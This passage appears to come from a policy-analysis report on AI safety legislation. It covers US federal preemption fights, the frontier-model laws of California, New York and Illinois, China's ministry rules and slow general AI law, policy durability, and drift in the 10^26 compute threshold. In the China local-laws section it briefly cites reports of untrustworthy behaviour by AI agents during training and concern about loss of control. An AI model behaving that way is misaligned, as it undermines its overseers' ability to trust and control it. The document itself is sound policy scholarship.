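Wiener won a San Francisco seat in the House of Representatives in November 2026. Crowell & Moring report that his federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards, fines for violating them and whistleblower protections. The independent verification resembles the audits that were dropped from SB 53. Ideas usually reach another legislature through copied text or lobbying, but Wiener will bring this one himself, after three years of negotiating over it.

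His election fits Parsons's first pattern if San Francisco's voters chose him for reasons other than his AI bills, such as his long record on housing. If the bills won him votes or donations, the idea helped him gain power. Either way, he will be one of 435 members, without the seniority usually needed to chair a committee.

It is harder to predict whether state laws make a federal one more likely. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) studied whether city smoking laws made state ones more likely. Local laws may build pressure for action at a higher level, which they call a snowball effect, or relieve it like a pressure valve, because the people who most wanted a law already have one. They found the snowball effect where legislatures had full-time members and large staffs, and where health advocates were strong. Part of their explanation is that ambitious legislators look for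 successful local policies to extend to a wider electorate, much as Wiener is doing.

Congress has full-time members, large staffs and several active AI safety groups, so the snowball effect seems more likely there. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on published plans, incident reports and audits closely resemble what the states had already enacted. But developers may also have come to support a federal law because they want it to preempt state laws.

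### Attempts at preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can stop states from legislating on a subject at all. It can block state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, as the first serious attempt to block state AI laws would have done.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate but must deal with federal money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. Forty state attorneys general had objected to the House version, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. After a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove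 the moratorium from the bill.

The moratorium had less opposition than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The 99 senators who voted for removal did not necessarily all want California to regulate frontier models.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify burdensome state AI laws, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funds. It exempted state laws on child safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that preempting state AI laws generally requires an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The funding threats did not stop New York or Illinois, but they may have discouraged other states, as the White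 House's letter may have done in Utah.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 offered states more in return for its three-year freeze. The freeze would have covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Similar duties would have applied nationally, and state attorneys general could still have enforced them. The draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

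Two safety groups liked parts of the draft but opposed the freeze. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the freeze would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state, Massachusetts, and her later drafts narrowed the preemption.

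### Where the sides stood by December 2026

On 22 November the National Governors Association called for a national framework that preserves state authority. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties agreed that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, while states keep control over uses of AI in areas they already supervise. Frontier safety seems to fall under federal oversight in this division, so the governors' position protects SB 53 less than the call to preserve state authority might suggest.

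State legislators have made a similar distinction. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, wants states to keep their powers over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill because Congress has not acted, and he opposes even a temporary freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

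At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said companies wanted one consistent national standard, not preemption for its own sake. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. Both accept a national law, but they disagree about whether states should be free to exceed it.

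### Laboratories or conflicting rules

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea from a 1932 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Research on smoking laws gives this idea some support. *When the smoke clears* finds that states were more likely to copy others that had succeeded in reducing youth smoking, especially if the copying states had professional legislatures or previous experience with local rules.

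Laws on frontier models are much harder to test by comparing states. Smoking rates can fall in one state and not in its neighbour, but a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. If an Illinois audit leads a company to fix a flaw, Californians benefit too, and a comparison of the two states would show no difference. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent are also rare, so a few years without one would prove little. States can still find out whether qualified auditors exist, what audits cost and whether incident reports contain anything useful. Congress will face the same questions if it writes a similar law.

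Experiments also require states to try different things. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) observes that states have copied one another's technology bills with few changes. After Hochul's amendments, New York's law is so similar to California's that we will learn little more from having both than from California's alone.

The same copying weakens the complaint about conflicting rules. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in danger, meets the deadlines of both California and New York. It can also hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in the other two states. These differences add to its costs, but it can obey all three laws. Schruers's best example of a contradiction comes from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. His concern for small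 businesses is also stronger there, since the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on very large companies.

State rules could still conflict. Legislators across the country introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour a leading role for California, say states need to harmonise their rules to limit the burden on developers. Schruers points out that nobody has settled what an AI audit should measure. If Illinois and California choose different standards, developers may have to pay for two audits of the same model. State laws can also affect people who had no vote on them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* compares the reach of California and New York to the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt European rules worldwide because it is simpler than running separate versions of a product.

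On present evidence, the case for a single national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI, because both the models and their risks cross state lines. This supports replacing the state laws with a federal law of similar strength, but not a moratorium on state laws without a federal replacement, which would leave developers with no binding duties under American frontier-safety law.

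None of the three panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so the next decisions will probably come from the states. In all three states that have acted so far, Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, so shared party views could explain the spread of these laws just as well as any of Shipan and Volden's mechanisms. If Utah's Republicans pass Fiefia's bill in 2027, the party explanation will look weaker.

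## China: law-making without party competition

In the United States and Britain, an AI safety idea can enter or leave policy when another party takes office. In China, the Communist Party appoints the senior officials, and no other party can replace it. If executive policies usually end because of elections, Chinese policies should last. If laws are slow because many players must consent to them, as veto-player theory holds, a country with one ruling party should legislate quickly.

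China regulated some uses of AI earlier than most countries. Its government first listed a general AI law in its plans in 2023, but China had not passed one by November 2026.

### Bargaining and experiment

Scholars have doubted since the 1980s that the Chinese state acts as one body. In *Policy making in China*, Lieberthal and Oksenberg (1988) studied decisions on energy, which involved the planning commission, the finance ministry and separate ministries for petroleum, coal and electric power. Top leaders could settle any question they took up, but many of the ministries and provinces below them had equal rank and could not order one another to cooperate. They had to bargain, and they referred disputes they could not resolve to leaders who had little time. Officials argued for decades over the Three Gorges dam, partly because provinces downstream would gain flood protection while Sichuan,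 upstream, would lose land.

This account became known as fragmented authoritarianism. According to *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism*, David Lampton mostly emphasised the bargaining, while Lieberthal and Oksenberg mostly described the institutions in which it took place. The model may fit energy policy better than rules on what chatbots can say. Energy ministries compete for money and large projects, whereas the Party supervises propaganda and online content more tightly, so chatbot rules may involve less bargaining.

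Another reason a national law may come late is that Chinese leaders often let local governments try out a policy before extending it to the whole country (Heilmann, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, 2008). Central ministries can also issue provisional rules and revise them after seeing the results. A formal law comes at the end of this process.

His *Experimentation under Hierarchy* covers the reorganisation of state-owned companies from 1978 to 2008. Local trials gave managers and officials practice with new methods and weakened opposition to reform. But the broadest changes came only after the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization. As in Kingdon's framework, the solutions were ready before there was pressure to use them.

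Local trials can mislead the central government too. Trial sites tend to be richer than average, so a policy that succeeded there may do worse elsewhere. Local officials may also experiment because their superiors have told them to. *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China*, which draws on more than 3,000 local regulations and fieldwork in two cities, finds that superiors now punish officials who fail to experiment. A wave of local AI laws might therefore reflect pressure from above more than local demand.

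### Quick rules from the ministries

Chinese ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, issued most of the early AI rules, often jointly with other ministries.

| In force or published | Instrument | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Yes | Online content and users' rights |
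| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media | Yes | Deception and labelling |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Yes | Prohibited content, data and users' rights |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Content, data, weapons and loss of control |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | No | The same risks, with more on loss of control |
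| January 2026 | AI clauses in the Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but general | Research, ethics and risk monitoring |

This route can be fast. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August. Biden's executive order is a closer comparison than the European Union's AI Act, which took years but was a statute. The order shows that an elected government can also act within months when no legislature has to vote.

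China already had most of the tools for regulating AI. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the country's approach to those that regulators had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. This fits the prediction from the Keynesian cases that a new idea enters policy sooner if it extends an existing state programme.

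There are signs of bargaining even without party competition. The Cyberspace Administration issued the April draft alone, but seven agencies, including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, issued the final version. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data and outputs were accurate, while the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Ministries that promote the industry may have insisted on the change, but companies and scholars had also objected during the public consultation.

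Enforcement became visible later. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the Cyberspace Administration announced penalties for generative AI services. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls this the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. Three companies had put services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Inspectors found problems in the sector that included a cloned voice, fake images of public figures and instructions for exposing people's private information.

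Ministries have continued to add rules. They drafted measures on human-like chatbots in late 2025, and these took effect in July 2026. In May 2026 the government issued a framework for AI agents, with compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the framework also sets a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027.

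### Two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. Officials use it when discussing banned political content, stolen data, espionage and the loss of human control over AI, so a count of Chinese "AI safety" policies can include policies on quite different problems.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed which words appear near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan* was "stability", followed by "testing" and "rights". "Generated content" and "labelling" were among the best-connected terms in the word network as a whole. The result depends on the choice of documents, and nearby words cannot show what an official meant in a particular sentence. Still, the result is a good reason to read each rule before counting it as evidence of concern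 about catastrophe.

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops only for internal use, even if the model is dangerous. They require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. But testing whether a chatbot avoids banned political topics reveals little about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

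Concern about catastrophic harm from AI entered Chinese policy through non-binding texts. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised the potential for such harm. The national standards committee on cybersecurity then warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might try to take control from humans. The framework's second version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

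China adopted binding content controls years before it had a detailed domestic text on catastrophic risk, and none of the binding rules in the table requires developers to test specifically for loss of control. The AI clauses in the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, call for better ethical standards and stronger risk monitoring but do not specify which models developers must test or for what. They became law in a similar way to provisions in the American defence bill, because legislators added them to a statute they were already revising.

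Officials still mix the two concerns. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, listed data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, then promised to keep AI under human control, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026). In November the national data agency proposed barring AI companies from producing content that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). That proposal concerns AI output, though it may also affect more serious risks.

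### The law that keeps returning

The general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws, each publish a yearly legislative plan:

| Year | State Council's plan | Standing Committee's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI law among bills in preparation | A research project in the five-year plan |
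| 2024 | Draft AI law among bills in preparation | A backup project |
| 2025 | General promise of AI legislation; no AI bill listed | Ministries to draft; debate "as appropriate" |
| 2026 | Promise to speed up "comprehensive" legislation; no AI bill listed | Ministries to draft; debate "as appropriate" |

These categories are easy to misread. Akin Gump, a law firm, told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council would submit a draft that year, but the plan had only listed the draft as in preparation. Changhao (2025) reported in *February 2025*, a newsletter on the legislature, that the science ministry, which was leading the work, had produced a "framework draft" by early 2025.

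The draft law then disappeared from the State Council's plan. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has long worked on AI legislation, argued that the new wording reflected a broader approach covering data, algorithms and particular uses as well as a general law. According to Geopolitechs, she pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and the revised Company Law had also been missing from some yearly plans before they passed. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes the change simply as a shift from a standalone law towards development within existing law.

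In May 2026 the State Council promised, in the preface to its 2026 legislative work plan, to accelerate comprehensive legislation on AI. A translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 others in preparation. The idea had therefore returned with stronger wording, but without the specific listing it had in 2023 and 2024.

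Of the 16 bills scheduled for submission in 2025, only four were still pending when the 2026 plan came out, according to the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026). So if the AI law is on the 2027 list of bills scheduled for submission, it will probably reach the legislature soon. Another promise to accelerate the law would be much weaker evidence of that.

On 3 November 2026 Wang promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that he also wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden on companies, the government plans transition periods and sandboxes where they can test products under looser rules. Wang gave no date for a bill.

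Other bodies have partly filled the gap. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, based on existing laws. Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026) reproduces the guidance, under which judges should distinguish between developers, providers and users when deciding who is liable. The guidance may help people who have been harmed, but it does not set up a system for testing models before release.

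### Local laws as scouts

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI ordinances in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. A larger group of local governments followed with drafts in 2026. According to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news weekly 瞭望, drafts in Jiangsu province and in cities including Nanjing, Suzhou and Xiamen had reached a first reading by October, and Guangzhou's was close to its third.

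The article's title calls these laws scouts for national legislation, a description close to Heilmann's account. Nanjing and Hangzhou propose limited trials of new technology whose risks are uncertain. Jiangsu would require AI providers to explain decisions that affect people's rights in fields such as health, finance and justice. 瞭望 links such provisions to keeping AI under human control and mentions recent reports of untrustworthy behaviour by agents during training. However, requiring providers to explain a decision to a patient would do little to contain an agent, so the drafts may be translating a fear of losing control of AI into a more familiar duty to explain decisions.

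Much of the drafts' content also came from national ministries, which had already required safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and labelling. The experiments are therefore partly about how to carry out national rules. Legal experts told the magazine that liability, citizens' rights and regulation across regions still need national law.

### How ideas reach the drafters

Party documents set the general direction. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to regulate AI safety. In April 2025, Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A planning commission spokesman repeated those three terms in July 2026, in a briefing covered by etnet's *《駐京專電》發改委：加快推動國家人工智能應用中試基地布局建設*. The repetition shows that officials had adopted the leadership's wording, but not who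 first suggested it.

Scholars supply more detailed proposals. Several law schools and institutes published a model AI law in April 2024 that would require licences for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for others. In October 2026 Zhejiang University released its own version. Scholars told Caixin that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before release and the burden on small firms (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026). Such drafts help get people used to new ideas, which Kingdon called "softening up" in his work on American policy, but the government has not said which parts, if any, it will use.

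Members of the legislature can propose laws too. One group suggested an AI law mainly to protect state secrets and prevent espionage. Shanghai delegate Quan Heng and several colleagues wanted risk categories similar to the European Union's. Their proposals go to committees, which report on them but do not have to advance them.

Specialists also have a route into policy through standards committees and state-linked research institutes. The committee behind the safety framework could describe loss of control without waiting for ministries to agree on a law. udn's *大陸國家發改委：AI成長新引擎 加強頂層設計與核心攻關* reports that the head of the planning commission visited the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory in May 2026 and discussed safety governance with its experts. The year before, the laboratory had helped write a framework for managing frontier risks. These specialists, who may form an epistemic community,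 clearly have access to officials, but their effect on the law is unclear.

### What concentrated power explains

China adopted AI rules quickly where a regulator could extend an existing system of content control. A general AI law affects many more ministries, and progress on one has not been quick, even under one-party rule. Changhao reports that a legislative committee formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies for a related bill on the digital economy, which suggests how many agencies a general AI law could involve. The difference in speed fits well with the view that authority in China is fragmented among agencies.

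The delay may also be deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China makes narrow rules first and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Leaders who put the industry's growth first might prefer to wait even if every ministry agreed on a draft. Sunak also chose not to pursue a law he could probably have passed.

Ministries' comments on the science ministry's draft could help decide between these explanations, but neither the comments nor the draft is public. Repeated disputes over who would enforce the law would support Lieberthal and Oksenberg's explanation, while evidence that leaders set aside an agreed draft would point to the leaders' preferences. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the law in the legislative committees' reports for 2025.

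There is even less evidence on persistence. China has not repealed its early AI rules, and local drafters still build on the 2023 measures, but these rules are only a few years old and the governing party has not changed since they were adopted. Leaders with no opposition to persuade and no election to lose can also drop a safety idea suddenly. In December 2022, for example, the government took only weeks to abandon most of the strict Covid controls it had kept for nearly three years.

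The legislature often publishes bills for comment, so if it took up a formal AI bill, researchers could at least compare it with the scholars' drafts and follow changes between readings. That record may still be incomplete. In February 2025, the Standing Committee reviewed a new draft of a law on private business but did not publish it along with another bill from the same session.

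## Why some policies last and others are undone

When China dropped its Covid controls, it also gave up the aim of suppressing every outbreak. In AI policy, a rule and the idea behind it often don't end together. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but California law now uses the same computing threshold to identify powerful models. An idea can also fade before the rule based on it, as monetarism did before Thatcher's government dropped its monetary targets.

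An idea that loses a vote can return. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied local American votes on preserving land. Towns that narrowly rejected a proposal later held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums on the subject than towns that narrowly passed one.

### The hazard rate

The revocation risk that Thrower estimated for executive orders is a hazard rate, the chance that a policy in force at the start of a period ends during it. The share of policies that survive several years is the product of the yearly chances of survival, each of which is one minus that year's hazard rate.

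Suppose a country has 100 executive orders and 100 statutes, all made on the same day, and the presidency changes party two years later. The rates below are invented, but they are consistent with Thrower's finding that orders are more likely to be undone after such a change.

| Year | Hazard, orders | Orders left | Hazard, statutes | Statutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98 | 5% | 95 |
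| 2 | 2% | 96 | 5% | 90 |
| 3 (new president) | 40% | 58 | 5% | 86 |
| 4 | 5% | 55 | 5% | 81 |
| 5 | 5% | 52 | 5% | 77 |

After two years, the orders look safer than the statutes. By the end of the third year, 58 orders remain compared with 86 statutes, and nearly all of the difference comes from that year. An average rate for orders would hide this. An order's survival under the president who signed it is also a poor guide to how long it will last, and that is all anyone can yet observe about Trump's AI orders.

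### Studies of survival

The 5% in the table is close to an estimate for real programmes. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the study by Berry, Burden and Howell found a new federal programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of ending or changing form during its first decade. At that rate, between 60 and 66 of every 100 programmes would last ten years intact. Patashnik thinks people believe government programmes last forever because they look at survivors such as Social Security and forget the dull ones that ended.

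Most programmes in that study spend money or provide services. The American centre for testing AI models resembles them, so it is probably most at risk of closure in its early years. A duty on developers to publish a safety plan costs the government little, so budget pressure is less likely to end it.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress leaves some significant laws as written but soon amends others to strengthen or weaken them. They found that a law's durability depended partly on conditions at enactment. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, and divided government and disagreement between the two chambers also affected durability. Later political conditions and court decisions also influenced whether Congress amended a law.

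Maltzman and Shipan's finding that laws passed under divided government are less durable seems to conflict with veto-player theory, which predicts that a law needing the consent of many players will be hard to change. But the theory assumes that the players' preferences stay fixed, and elections change them. A law written by several factions also tends to contain clauses that some of them accepted reluctantly and will try to remove when they have the votes. Both the finding and the theory can be right if such laws are hard to repeal but easy to amend. If a Democratic Congress and President Trump agree on a frontier-model law in 2027, it will be of this less durable kind, though a later amendment could make it stricter.

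It is hard to tell whether passing a policy makes a difference in the long run, because a popular policy might have arrived anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff therefore compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, using more than 800 U.S. state policies decided by referendum since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote probably had much the same support as one that won 49.5%, so a large difference in what happened to them later must come mainly from the result itself.

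A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. Freitas-Groff found little sign that voters came to like a policy once they had it. His data fit a simpler explanation, that people stop paying attention after the vote and nobody tries to reopen the question.

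He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Wiener's bills in California followed that course. Persistence was lower for measures that had drawn more news coverage or directly affected more people.

That last result is a reason not to apply the 40-point gap to AI. Attention to AI has been rising, and politicians have a reason to revisit old decisions each time new models come out. Freitas-Groff also measured whether a policy was in force, not whether it still achieved anything. A rule on model testing could stay in a state's code for decades after developers had stopped building the kind of model it describes.

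### Who defends a policy

Paul Pierson, a political scientist, offers a different explanation of why policies last. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he asked why Reagan and Thatcher cut social spending less than they had hoped. Pensions and benefits had created large groups of recipients who noticed any cut and voted accordingly. Political scientists call this policy feedback, because a policy changes the politics that later determine whether it survives. In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Capoccia lists other things that people acquire under a set of rules and would lose if those rules ended, including skills, privileges and networks of contacts.

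AI safety rules need defenders if they are to last, but they have no obvious equivalent of pensioners, who defend public pensions because they receive them. If a safety rule prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, but nobody receives a payment or knows what would have happened without the rule. The costs fall on a few companies that know exactly what they pay.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines reforms with the same weakness. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates. Congress kept its power to grant new loopholes, lobbyists kept asking for them, and much of the reform eroded. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines invested heavily in networks that made sense only in a free market. By then, few people had both a reason and the means to restore the old system.

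The FRONTIER Act might create such defenders, because it would license private organisations to verify developers' safety work, and their income would depend on the law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, calls for a "competitive market" in which the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is unreliable. But verifiers who want business from developers might defend audits while lobbying to make them easier to pass.

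Developers can also come to defend a policy. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), expects less industry resistance to a federal law modelled on those of New York and Illinois because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the state laws. A company that already meets a rule has less to gain from repeal and may want its rivals to meet the rule too.

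An agency with staff and a budget can also protect an idea by keeping people working on it when ministers lose interest. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. But opponents can defund an office, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment.

*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) examines how policies can also provoke opposition from the people they hurt. The companies with the most to lose from an AI safety rule can hire lobbyists immediately, while a profession of AI auditors who would support the rule may take years to form. So a rule is at risk early on, even if it will eventually have many supporters.

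### Start dates and expiry dates

Legislators can affect whether a law lasts by choosing when it takes effect. Scheffler (2024) studied the parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later removed or scaled back, some before they took effect. He partly blames what he calls "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which a choice that helps a law pass also makes it easier to undo. For example, the law's tax on expensive employer health plans was to begin in 2018, eight years after the Act passed. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in December 2019, so nobody paid it. Illinois's audits of frontier developers don't begin until 2028, which gives companies time to prepare and to lobby.

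Veto players normally make an existing law hard to repeal. An expiry clause reverses that advantage, because the law's supporters must assemble a majority to keep it. In 1994, Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft limited preemption with an expiry date. Saxena reports that its freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, so the states would have regained their powers if the two parties could not agree. A proposal from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, applies the same device to companies by requiring federal charters, renewable every ten years. The largest companies would also need the approval of Congress. Deadlock in Congress would then hurt a developer, whereas it would help one if a safety law were due to expire.

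Review clauses require an official to report on whether a rule still works but leave the rule in force during the review. For example, California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

### Policy drift and the compute threshold

A rule can lose its effect without anybody amending it. Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, called this policy drift in a 2004 article on American social protection, which had weakened although Congress made few formal cuts. In Capoccia's summary, drift is often deliberate, because politicians leave a rule alone when they expect changing conditions to alter its effect. A standard example is the federal minimum wage, which Congress set at $7.25 an hour from July 2009. Over the next fifteen years, inflation reduced its value while the rate stayed the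 same.

A fixed limit on training computation can drift much faster than that. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is E, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^26 ÷ E^t operations after t years.

A capability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later at the lowest of these rates. The requirement would have fallen below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months at that rate, or after seven months at the highest. The range is so wide that nobody can say how much protection a given threshold will provide by the time a legislature has passed it.

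Developers can also get more from a model after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that does more work on each question. It finds that neither Biden's order nor the AI Act attached any duty to computation used in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. It also reports the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

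This suggests that legislatures should keep lowering the threshold, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the 10^26 threshold will rise over time, so that it continues to affect only a small number of systems. They disagree because one number served two purposes in 2023. A threshold has to rise with the leading developers' spending if it is meant to catch them, but fall if it is meant to catch a dangerous capability that takes less computation each year to achieve. SB 53's revenue test partly avoids the choice by sparing small firms the heaviest duties when computation becomes cheap, though it would also spare a small firm that built a dangerous model efficiently.

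Veto players can keep a law on the books without preserving its effect, because the approvals needed to repeal a threshold are also needed to update it. An opponent who lacks the votes for repeal can block amendments and wait for drift to make the threshold outdated. The usual measure would still give the statute a hazard rate of zero throughout.

The usual remedy is to let officials update the number. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change its threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Trump's June 2026 order has no fixed number and relies on the National Security Agency's judgement. But an official who can tighten a definition in a month can loosen it just as fast. Fathom proposes a middle course in which statute sets the aim and the verifiers choose the tests.

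### Tracing 10^26

The history of the computing threshold is a good test of whether an idea can outlast the policy that contains it. Biden's order applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". If a later policy used the same number, that alone would be weak evidence of copying, since the number is round and specialists often mention it. Finding the whole phrase in a later policy is better evidence, because there are many other ways to write the same limit.

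| Text | What it shares with earlier texts | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed 2024 | The order's phrase, plus a training cost above $100 million | Strong |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | The order's phrase; same sponsor as SB 1047 | Strong |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Almost all of SB 53's wording | Strong |
| HB 286, Utah, failed 2026 | SB 53's threshold, revenue limit and 15-day reporting deadline | Moderate |
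| FRONTIER Act, Congress, pending | The order's phrase and SB 53's definitions | Strong |

The link between California and Washington is the easiest to show, because the federal bill shares wording with California's SB 53. *The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". SB 53 uses the same three phrases. Both also cover anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the same office says the count of operations includes those used in later substantial modifications of a model, and SB 53 has a similar rule.

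The source of Utah's HB 286 is less certain. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill uses the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but Fiefia introduced it months before the federal bill. Its combination of limits suggests that he followed California, though his drafters could have worked from proposals that circulated among legislators in several states.

The order also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. S. 5616, a bill in the U.S. Congress of 2023–24 that did not pass, reused this limit to define the data centres it covered, again in "integer or floating-point operations".

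So the wording outlived the order, but the order may not be the reason the threshold spread. In July 2023, three months before Biden signed it, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had given 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might oversee such models. Specialists who knew the paper could have brought the number to California even without the order. The order probably made the threshold easier for Wiener to defend, since he could point out that the federal government already used it. Drafts and emails from his office in the winter of 2023–24 could show which text his staff were using.

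The compute threshold changed less than the duties attached to it. Biden's executive order required developers to report to the government, SB 1047 would have limited which models they could release, and SB 53 requires them to publish safety plans. The most technical part of a policy may be the easiest to reuse because it commits legislators to so little, since they can agree on which models to regulate without agreeing on what to do about them.

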